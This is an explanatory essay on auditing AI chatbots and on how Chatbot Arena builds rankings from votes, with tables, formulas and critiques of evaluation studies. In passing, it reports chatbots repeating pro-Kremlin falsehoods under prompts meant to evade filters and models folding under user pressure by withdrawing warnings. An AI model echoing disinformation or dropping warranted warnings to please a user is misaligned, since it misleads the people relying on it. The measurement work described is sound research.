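Writing the codebook can take longer than using it. For *Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026), researchers spent two to three months developing a coding scheme and about a month applying it to 24 hours of classroom video, and the whole process took four to five months for one variable. For *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts met weekly to annotate tutoring sessions. They had a first codebook in January 2026 and the final one in July. Both projects studied teaching, not AI answers, but an auditor who starts without a codebook faces the same kind of work.

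Much of this work only has to be done once. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write 1,646 scoring guides for an AI system that updates patients' records. A language model then applied the guides to seven successive versions of the system, so clinicians did not have to review each result.

Human coding is expensive, so audits tend to use small samples, which can't reliably separate similar systems. Suppose two assistants make errors in 18% and 22% of their answers. An audit would need about 1,600 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an hour per answer, checking them would take about 3,200 hours. But about 60 answers from each would be enough to distinguish error rates of 10% and 30%. Small audits can therefore expose serious faults but are poorly suited to ranking similar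 systems.

### The auditor's choice of prompts

Collecting more answers does not help if the prompts are a poor match for the research question. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33.55% of the time, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The next month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on pro-Kremlin claims. Only 21 of 416 answers, or 5%, supported the disinformation.

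Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme. They also say that its prompts were designed to evade safety filters, and that it failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it writes prompts to represent innocent users, users who already believe the claim, and people trying to produce propaganda. It calls the provocative prompts "a feature, not a bug", because people with an agenda use chatbots.

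A test with hostile prompts is useful to anyone worried about propagandists, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary reader will come across a falsehood. The six-fold gap can't be attributed to prompts alone, because the two audits also differed in their chatbots and coding. Separate rates for each type of prompt would have helped readers interpret the results. NewsGuard offers prompts to researchers who ask, but it publishes results in aggregate without naming the chatbots.

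The 5% is not very reliable either. The researchers put each prompt to four copies of each chatbot in two cities, so each prompt accounts for 32 answers. Three of the four chatbots rarely changed their answer when asked again, so the 416 answers hold far less information than answers to 416 different questions would. Replacing one harmless prompt with one that fooled every chatbot every time would have raised the rate from 5% to about 13%.

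The choice of prompts can alter comparisons between companies as well. Parikh repeated the test of models under pressure on six new scenes, chosen from eight candidates because models had responded to them differently. This is a sensible way to find differences, but it makes the results a poor estimate of everyday behaviour. In one scene, a user one semester short of finishing nursing school wants to leave and run an online shop. The models folded in 83% of runs, mostly by taking back their warnings, which many people would consider reasonable. That scene produced most of the difference between companies in how often their models folded on the new scenes.

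### Results about old systems

An audit describes systems as they were when tested, and they may have changed by the time anyone reads it. Alyukov and colleagues collected all their answers on 22 April 2025 and published on 15 October, 176 days later. The journal received the manuscript on 18 June, so about two-thirds of the delay came after submission.

Their delay was modest for the field. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Half of them appeared at least 474 days after the release of the newest model they tested. Of those published in 2026 for which Gabashvili could identify a successor model, 97% came out after the successor.

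The evidence is mixed on whether human assessment explains the age of the models in published studies. At submission or preprint posting, the newest model was a median of 314.5 days old in studies with human assessors and 261 days old in those with automated ones. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the gap was not statistically significant, but the analysis could easily have missed a real difference because Gabashvili could identify the type of assessor in only 40% of cases and just 60 studies relied on people. When age was measured at publication, the adjusted difference was statistically significant.

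Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average lag between a model's release and the publication of studies testing it grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Of the journal articles that had usable records and were published after a successor to the tested model came out, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. Randomised trials tested especially old models, but this difference disappeared among studies of model families still under development.

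Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that researchers' choice of model explains the trials' extra lag better than the time needed for rigorous work does. But they had only 22 trials of current model families, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Researchers running a long trial have to choose a model early, and its developer may have abandoned it before the trial ends.

Researchers also often test weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in thousands of papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The typical gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a capability index. Faster publication would not close this gap, because it already existed when the models were tested. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the evaluation date, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions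 about "AI" in general, so many readers would not notice that the results were old.

Audits can be much quicker. Parikh ran the extra scenes on 22 September 2026, included three models released that day, and dated the paper the same month. Language models did most of the coding, and people checked a small sample. The results also show that it is risky to guess what an old audit would find if it were repeated today. Newer models generally folded less often, but all nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded both times in the nursing-school scene.

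## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

Voters in an arena choose the better of two answers, without the written rules that a coder follows. A single vote carries little information, so the platform combines many votes using a statistical model, which has its own assumptions.

### One battle

Suppose a visitor asks for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The platform draws two models, sends both the same prompt and shows the answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for one answer. In the version the 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper describes, a visitor who can't choose can keep chatting with both models, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site then draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

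The platform's creators asked for comparisons instead of marks because it is hard to get so many different people to mark by the same standard. Auditors deal with this problem through a codebook and training, which a visitor choosing between two emails doesn't need.

Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. Its *FAQ* explains that a vote counts only if the visitor cast it before seeing the models' names. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two filters that Arena tightened in July 2025. One removes conversations in which users try to make the models reveal their identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. The other reduces the number of very common prompts and removes about 10% of votes.

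### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two models' scores into a chance of winning. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two Arena scores. If A leads by 20 points, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)), or about 52.9%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%.

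The platform has to work backwards from votes to scores. With two models, this is easy. If A wins 60 of 100 battles, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap that predicts those odds is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. LMSYS (2024) explained that this is a standard logistic regression. The starting point is arbitrary; the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Arena code that starts from 1000.

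A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so a model's percentage is its outright wins plus half its ties. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 35% of those between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, a 20-point lead, which gives A 52.9%, means that A wins about 35.4% of battles outright and B wins about 29.6%.

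### Why Arena gave up Elo updates

At first the platform used Elo ratings, which change after every battle. The winner gains K × (1 − the predicted chance of winning), and the loser loses the same amount. K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating.

The order of the battles affects Elo scores. Suppose two models both start at 1000, K is 32 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then a mild upset and earns slightly more points, so B finishes about three points ahead. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. A joint Bradley–Terry fit gives the two models equal scores in either case.

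Elo updates give recent games more weight, which suits chess players better than AI models that stay the same between releases. LMSYS's December 2023 post, *Chatbot Arena*, also pointed out that the platform has the full record of battles, so it has no reason to process them one at a time. Before switching to a joint fit, LMSYS had worked around the extra weight on recent games by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results, which gave stable scores but margins of error that were too wide. The joint fit produced almost the same ranking with better margins. *SciArena* (2025), a paper about a similar platform for scientific questions, chose the joint fit for the same reason.

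### How many votes a gap needs

Confirming a small gap between two models takes many votes. If A and B are compared directly and every vote picks a winner, the observed win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of votes. The table shows how many votes it takes to shrink that margin to the size of the lead.

| Lead in points | Chance that the leader wins | Direct votes needed |
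|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,640 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

These are minimums. With 1,160 votes, the platform would still fail to detect a true 20-point lead clearly about half the time. It would need about 2,400 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

No arena could collect that many votes for every pair. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text ranking on 22 November, with 9,241,799 votes. Those models form almost 91,000 pairs, so the average pair has only about 100 votes. Many pairs probably have no votes at all. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the Arena data covered 129 models but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs.

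An arena can use shared opponents to compare models that have few or no direct votes between them. If A beats C 60% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat B about 69% of the time. This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison because it contains the errors of both results. For evenly matched models, 200 votes on A against C and 200 on B against C are about as informative as 100 direct votes. With ten shared opponents and 200 votes on each pairing, the equivalent rises to about 1,000 direct votes.

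The number of battles also varies greatly between models. In research that Michigan Engineering described, Bradley–Terry rankings could be accurate if all models had similar numbers of comparisons, but Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles from over-represented pairings. This makes the scores fairer to new models but widens the intervals, because reweighting doesn't supply the missing votes.

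### Intervals and tied ranks

Arena publishes a 95% interval with each score. These rows come from a recent version of Arena's text ranking:

| Place | Company | Score | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 | 1516–1536 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 | 1517–1527 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 | 1505–1517 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 | 1501–1513 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
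| 23 | OpenAI | 1485 | 1481–1489 | 43,925 | 13–34 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 | 1475–1495 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

A model's rank spread runs from its best possible place to its worst. To find the best, Arena counts the models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval and adds one. Both Google models' intervals lie entirely above the fourth model's, so its best possible place is third. To find the worst, Arena counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval and adds one.

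Arena introduced this display in November 2025. The 2024 paper had ranked models only by their best possible place, so models with overlapping intervals often shared a rank. That rule favoured models with few votes, because fewer votes give a wider interval. In the table, the OpenAI and Moonshot models have the same score, but the old rule would rank Moonshot's 9th and OpenAI's 13th only because Moonshot's interval is wider. Arena now sorts by score and shows the uncertainty separately.

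The new definition of a tie is less successful. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. Taken literally, this makes the first and fourth models tied, because either could be third, even though the fourth model's whole interval lies below the first's. Comparing the intervals themselves is safer, but a slight overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. The second and third models are 11 points apart, and if their errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is only about eight points.

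### One strength per model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor the same strength against every opponent. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by comparing the direct results between two AI models with the results implied by their matches against shared opponents. For unrelated AI models, their measure of agreement was 0.99. It would be 1 if Bradley–Terry were exactly right.

For versions of the same model, however, the measure was 1.28, so direct results were more lopsided than the scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 battles with a winner, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. That is a gap of about 105 points instead of 73. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those details and the better one wins more consistently, while votes between unrelated models depend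 more on taste.

The order of the ranking barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this. The effect is also smaller when ties count as half wins, as they do in Arena's scores, because related models tie more often. It matters most to a company that wants to know how much its new version improves on the last one. Direct battles between the two versions are a better guide to that than the difference in their scores.

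### No cycles

A single score per model also rules out cycles. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) describes this condition as one of the least restrictive forms of transitivity.

Real contests can break even this rule. The ratings in *CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a chess-playing AI, imply that a program called Otter scored about 53% against a weakened version of the Stockfish engine, and that this version scored about 65% against CHSM8. But CHSM8 scored 56.1% against Otter. No set of three ratings, one for each program, can reproduce all three results.

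The evidence on whether Arena votes contain such cycles is mixed. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), a paper about a platform that collects votes inside real apps, found signs of possible cycles in Chatbot Arena's data and fewer in its own. That comparison relies on how widely the models scatter on a plot, and it favours the platform that the paper presents. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted Arena votes hardly any better than the ordinary model. Cycles are therefore probably too rare or too weak to distort the ranking much. Toyoda cautions that failing to detect a violation doesn't prove transitivity, and proposes a test that could provide evidence for it, but tried the test only on simulated data.

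### A stable mix of prompts and voters

The scores also assume that prompts and voters stay much the same. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70B varied widely by topic. With a language model as the judge, GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. These rates equal leads of about 585 and 23 points on the chess-style scale. The paper used only 30 prompts per topic, so the figures are rough, but the overall gap between two models clearly depends on how many visitors ask about programming.

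In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into battles since March. The new prompts were longer and harder and involved more coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. It added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for both biases. But those terms don't correct for the change in prompts, so a model that is good at coding could gain points without having improved.

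An earlier case shows how hard it is to tell a change in models from a change in voters. In late 2023 LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4, which gave the March version a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. The March version had been off the site since the summer, so different people might have judged the two versions, using different prompts and comparing them with different opponents. LMSYS brought it back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. This made it more likely that voters really preferred the older version.

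### The 2024 check against experts

By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. For the 2024 paper, its creators checked the quality of these votes on 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at UC Berkeley served as expert judges. They didn't know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine.

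The table gives the published agreement rates, with rough estimates in brackets of how often the same raters would have agreed by chance. The estimates are based on how often each rater preferred GPT-4 Turbo, and they exclude ties.

| Raters | Battles with Llama-2-13B | Battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
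| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

The paper concludes that the votes are of decent quality, because the crowd agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. This is less impressive given that GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, which made agreement by chance likely. On the Llama battles, the crowd and the first expert agreed no more often than chance would predict. On the GPT-3.5 battles, the experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, which suggests that many of those prompts had no clearly better answer. The paper also attributes some disagreement to prompts without a correct answer, and most of the remaining gap between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

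A ranking can still be right when some votes are wrong, as long as the totals favour the better model, and here they did. The crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the experts 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo therefore leads by about 254 points on the crowd's votes, and by about 370 and 329 points on the experts'. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, so an arena probably makes models look closer than careful readers would find them. If the mistakes are not random, for example because voters favour a certain style, the order could change too.

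The check is also old, and it was small enough that chance alone could move each agreement rate by six points or more. It covered match-ups in which the better model was fairly obvious, so it is weak evidence on whether voters can separate today's top models, which are often only a few points apart.

### Present scale and published method

A conference poster for *Chatbot Arena* gave a total of 1.5 million votes in mid-2024, and Arena's own count had reached 82 million by June 2026. The 2026 total includes votes for separate rankings of images, video, search and web development. The text ranking, which is the relevant one for chat assistants, is based on 9.2 million votes.

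Arena's ranking policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears. With 1,000 votes, the interval would be roughly 20 points either way, too wide to place a new model precisely among models with similar scores. Most of the leading models have far more votes.

In December 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, released the code for its rankings as a free package named Arena-Rank. Anyone can run it on the votes Arena has published and check that the method works as described. Arena (2026) also released the complete history of its rankings in April. Outsiders still can't recompute the current ranking, because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes. The 2025 release that Bakshi and colleagues used contains 135,634 votes.

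### What an arena does well

Visitors constantly write new prompts, so a developer can't prepare for an arena just by training on a fixed list of questions. The prompts are also more varied than any audit team could plan. The 2024 paper sorted them into 600 topics, the largest making up only about 1% of the total, and counted more than 100 languages, although 77% of the conversations were in English. The paper acknowledges that the visitors were probably mostly AI enthusiasts and researchers, so their questions are real but not typical of everyone's.

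The blind, paired design is a strength. The same person judges both answers to the same prompt, so a difficult question or a harsh voter affects both models equally.

Arenas are also fast. Arena added GPT-5 to its text ranking on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it and 11 weeks before the EBU published its figures on older models. Scores can appear this early because companies let visitors try models under code names before release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until enough votes arrive for the public version.

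## What an arena vote measures

An arena collects votes quickly, but without the reasons behind them. A visitor who picks the answer on the left may have found it more accurate, better organised, friendlier or longer, and the site records the same vote each time. The ranking's meaning therefore depends on which of these qualities voters reward.

### The construct validity objection

In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticised the way AI companies use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. "I think the benchmarks lack construct validity," she said. She knew of no benchmark whose makers had established that it measured understanding. For example, passing a medical licensing exam does not establish that a model gives patients good advice.

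Bender was speaking about benchmarks in general, and the article went on to present Chatbot Arena as part of a promising alternative, but her objection applies to arenas too. Anyone who reads an Arena score as a measure of accuracy or helpfulness needs evidence that voters reward those qualities, and a count of votes doesn't provide it.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes do little to enforce factual correctness and favour answers that seem helpful. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. But its evidence concerns how companies test models on the platform and how often the platform shows them, not why people vote as they do. Persuasiveness is also a construct, so critics who say that votes measure it need evidence, just as companies do when they say that votes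 measure quality.

### Benchmarks have the same problem

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even by a generous standard that accepted, for instance, authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

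Arena does fairly well by these standards. It publishes a confidence interval with every score, and its creators checked a sample of votes against experts' judgments. Its prompts come from people who wanted an answer, whereas fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Its weak point is its definition of what it measures. Users vote for what the *Chatbot Arena* paper calls "the preferred response", and each user decides what makes a response preferable.

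The decimal places make the review's percentages look more precise than they are. Two reviewers coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524. A different team using the same codebook could have reached noticeably different figures, though its results probably wouldn't have reflected well on the field either.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. For safety concepts, the correlations were often weak. Rankings on one widely reported test of social bias resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test is bad, because two reasonable tests may define the same concept differently.

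Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human scoring, so their results don't cover arenas, but the same check would work for an arena. If votes measure helpfulness, the Arena ranking should resemble other rankings of helpfulness more closely than it resembles a ranking of models by answer length.

### Preference as the construct

Arena's defenders can reply that votes measure preference, which is what they want to measure. The platform's creators called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" on a conference poster for *Chatbot Arena*. LMArena later described human preferences as essential to building better AI and as "subjective, diverse, and complex". On this view, a person who asks for a wedding toast and prefers the funnier of two drafts is the best judge of which is better.

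The reply is convincing for the toast, but much weaker when the visitor lacks a fact that would change the vote. Someone who asks when a pharmacy closes may prefer the clearer of two answers, and may regret it on finding the door locked. The vote records the visitor's preference before the trip. An informed preference is arguably the one that matters to a person choosing an assistant, but an arena has no way to collect it.

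Satisfaction is also different from preference. A visitor can find both answers useless and still vote for the better one, which adds a win to its model's record.

The platform has never relied entirely on the reply that whatever visitors prefer is better by definition. Its researchers have put a good deal of effort into separating style from substance. If the reply were right, a liking for long answers and bullet points would be part of the result and would need no correction.

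### Style control

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the researchers set out to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. They suspected length and formatting. For every battle, they measured the difference between the two answers in length, counted in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. They then added these differences to the Bradley–Terry regression:

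P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, before conversion to the chess-style scale. Each z is one of the four style differences in that battle, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. Without the style terms, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The computer searches for the strengths and the style weights at the same time, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style would predict.

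Each style difference is proportional to the total for both answers:

z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then normalised the values so that the weights were comparable:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
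| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters by far the most. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual when normalising, an answer that is one unit longer has about 1.28 (e^0.249) times the odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would then win 56% of the time. That advantage is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, while an extra unit of lists is worth about five.

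An adjustment of this size can rearrange the ranking:

| Model | Place on all prompts | Place on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Models were often tied in the rankings at the time, so a modest change in score could move a model several places. Even so, the two small models fell a long way, and the top model kept its place.

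### Clear writing and decoration

Style control doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. Two models might usually give answers one unit longer than their rivals', one because it explains a step that readers would otherwise miss and the other because it pads. The regression includes only the length, so it lowers both ratings by about 43 points. This corrects for the padding but also removes credit for the useful explanation.

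The weights for lists show how such a mistake arises. With formatting alone in the regression, lists have a weight of 0.111, but this falls to 0.031 once length is included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes some of the effect of length to lists. Every version of the regression leaves out accuracy and clarity, so if careful answers tend to be longer, it will attribute some of the effect of care to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step might make an answer both longer and better.

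Formatting is just as ambiguous. A numbered list helps someone replacing a tap but adds nothing to an answer that needs one sentence, and the regression counts it as a list in both cases.

The adjustment also misses any decoration that nobody has measured. LMArena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression, using a language model to classify tone on a five-step scale. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate that a 100-point lead would predict. With these features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

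The 64% is a raw win rate, so part of it may come from stronger models that happened to be cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena thinks this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Removing the effect of a tone those visitors asked for would make the score a worse measure of how well the model did the job.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. An arena can also keep differences in speed from affecting votes by showing both answers at once, but it can't do the same for length because length is part of the answer.

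An experiment would be more informative than a regression. Researchers could write a plain and a padded version of the same answer and show visitors one or the other at random. In 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of this kind. Wu and Aji came closer to this in *Style Over Substance*, where crowdworkers, experts and language models compared answers with planted flaws. The paper found that the raters were too forgiving of factual errors.

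### Reasons behind developers' choices

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tried to work out people's reasons from their choices, using about 500 choices from each of three settings: code suggestions inside an editor, edits developers had requested, and coding questions from Chatbot Arena.

To list possible reasons for people's choices, three engineers studied 30 examples from each setting and explained which option they preferred and why. A language model proposed further criteria based on differences between the answers. After merging similar items, the team had ten criteria for each setting, such as brevity, error handling and attention to the details of the user's problem. Another language model decided which option better met each criterion, and the team used logistic regression to estimate how much each criterion counted in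 people's choices. They repeated the regression with the choices of 13 judge models (models that compare answers in place of people).

People and judge models gave significantly different weights to eight criteria. On the Chatbot Arena questions, the judge models put too much weight on explanations of the code and too little on solutions that fitted the problem. People preferred the shorter explanations, which suggests that arena voters don't always reward length. LMSYS's length effect is an average over all kinds of prompts, and developers who want working code may well have less patience for prose than other visitors.

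Mittal and colleagues report only the gaps between people's weights and the models' weights. Their results therefore show that developers give problem-specific detail more weight than judge models do, but not whether developers give it more weight than anything else. As with the weights for style, a reason missing from the list can inflate the weight of a related one. The model that applied the criteria gave very similar scores when the team ran it twice, which is evidence that its scores are reliable but not that developers would have scored the code the same way.

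Any list of reasons will also leave some votes unexplained. The team had other people judge 30 pairs from each setting and compared the majority's choice with the original user's. The two matched on 25 pairs for editor suggestions, 21 for chat (70%, with an interval of 52% to 83%) and 20 for edits. The original users knew their own projects, and some of their reasons would have been invisible to anyone else.

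Sometimes voters may have had no reason for their choice. For editor suggestions, the team kept only cases where the developer had accepted the second option, because people may accept the first without properly looking at the other. That precaution was sensible, but it isn't possible in a ranking based on every vote.

### Letting voters run the code

People often misjudge code they have only read. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena that runs the code for them. A visitor who asks for a photo gallery gets two working web pages and can click through them, edit the code and run it again. The site shows neither result until both models have finished, so a faster model gains no advantage. Visitors can also separately judge qualities such as correctness, efficiency and interface design.

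Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models from over 500 IP addresses. Fifteen volunteer experts contributed to the data. The team ranked the models using 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code had run and the user had written at least two prompts.

The study had no comparison group of voters who saw only the code, so it can't show how much running the code changed people's votes. Instead, fifteen judge models predicted the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as screenshots or printed output. Thirteen did better with the results. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 54.6% to 63.8%. The voters had seen the programs running, so the improvement suggests that what they saw influenced their choices.

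That influence could still be superficial. Voters may have gone from preferring tidy code to preferring web pages with attractive colours and layouts. But among the 13 models that improved, the average gain for problem solving, where the output is often plain text, was about seven points, compared with five for games and three for websites. Only diagrams, at 14 points, and scientific computing, also at about seven, gained as much or more, although Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains for problem solving as smaller. Voters were probably responding both to how the program looked and to whether it worked.

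Asking voters for their reasons is more direct than inferring them. *DSArena* (2026) describes an arena for data analysis that collects voters' reasons along with their blind votes and records features of the analysis and the finished report. People don't always know why they prefer something, but researchers can at least compare the stated reasons with those features.

### Surge AI's reading of 500 votes

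Surge AI, a company that sells data labelled by experts, reread the answers behind 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of the votes. It concluded that visitors skim for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis over accuracy. Surge benefits if AI developers lose faith in free votes from the public, so its method deserves a close look.

In one of Surge's examples, a visitor voted for an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117, so a cook who followed the advice could have had far too much batter or far too little. In the other example, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Both votes rewarded real errors, but Surge picked the examples as illustrations, so they can't show how often this happens.

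The 52% is surprisingly high. In the platform's own 2024 check, experts disagreed with the crowd on 17% to 27% of battles. If Surge's readers had to choose one of two answers, they would have disagreed with about half of the votes by tossing a coin, so the figure, taken literally, would mean that the votes bore no relation to Surge's view of quality. It is less extreme if Surge also counted cases where one side called a tie and the other chose a winner, but the company doesn't explain how it handled ties.

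Surge also doesn't report who the readers were, how it chose the votes, whether two readers judged the same battle, or whether readers were blind to the original vote. A reader who knows which answer won, and expects to find errors in it, will probably find more of them. Without a measure of agreement, we can't tell how often Surge's readers would have disagreed with one another. Mittal and colleagues' small test suggests that careful people can differ on a third of pairs without anybody making a mistake. Surge also gives no timings for the claim about two seconds. Its figure is therefore a reason to audit the votes properly, but not a usable estimate of how many are wrong.

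### Rising standards

Voters can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* using models that stayed the same, such as dated versions that companies had promised not to alter and models with published weights. They found 1,260,967 blind votes from between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were fixed. Their regression compared each pair of models only with itself at other times, so better or worse models joining the site could not explain a change in the verdicts.

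Voters became steadily harsher. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024. The share rose in all of them, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The choice between the two answers was much more stable. These are the monthly changes from January to August 2024, when most of the voting took place:

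| Outcome for the same pair of models | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.96 |
| Tie | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of votes with a winner | 0.00 |

The stronger model's share was less clearly stable in 2023. It fell by as much as nine points in the first months, when the site had few votes and models, and then levelled off.

The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder questions alone don't explain it. It also continued between changes to the website. Voter turnover can't fully explain it either. The researchers followed individual voters by a coded form of their internet address, and those who stayed for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first vote.

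Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. This is plausible, but the data don't show whether people raised their standards or read more closely, and several people may share an internet address. The researchers also couldn't check whether visitors had judged identical text, because the released records contain no prompts or answers.

The result supports the defence that Arena measures preference, as long as preference means a choice between two answers. It gives less support to the claim that Arena measures satisfaction. By August 2024, an average model on the site would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often as before, in 20.6% of battles compared with 19.4%. The ranking showed that the models had improved, but not that visitors were still about as hard to satisfy.

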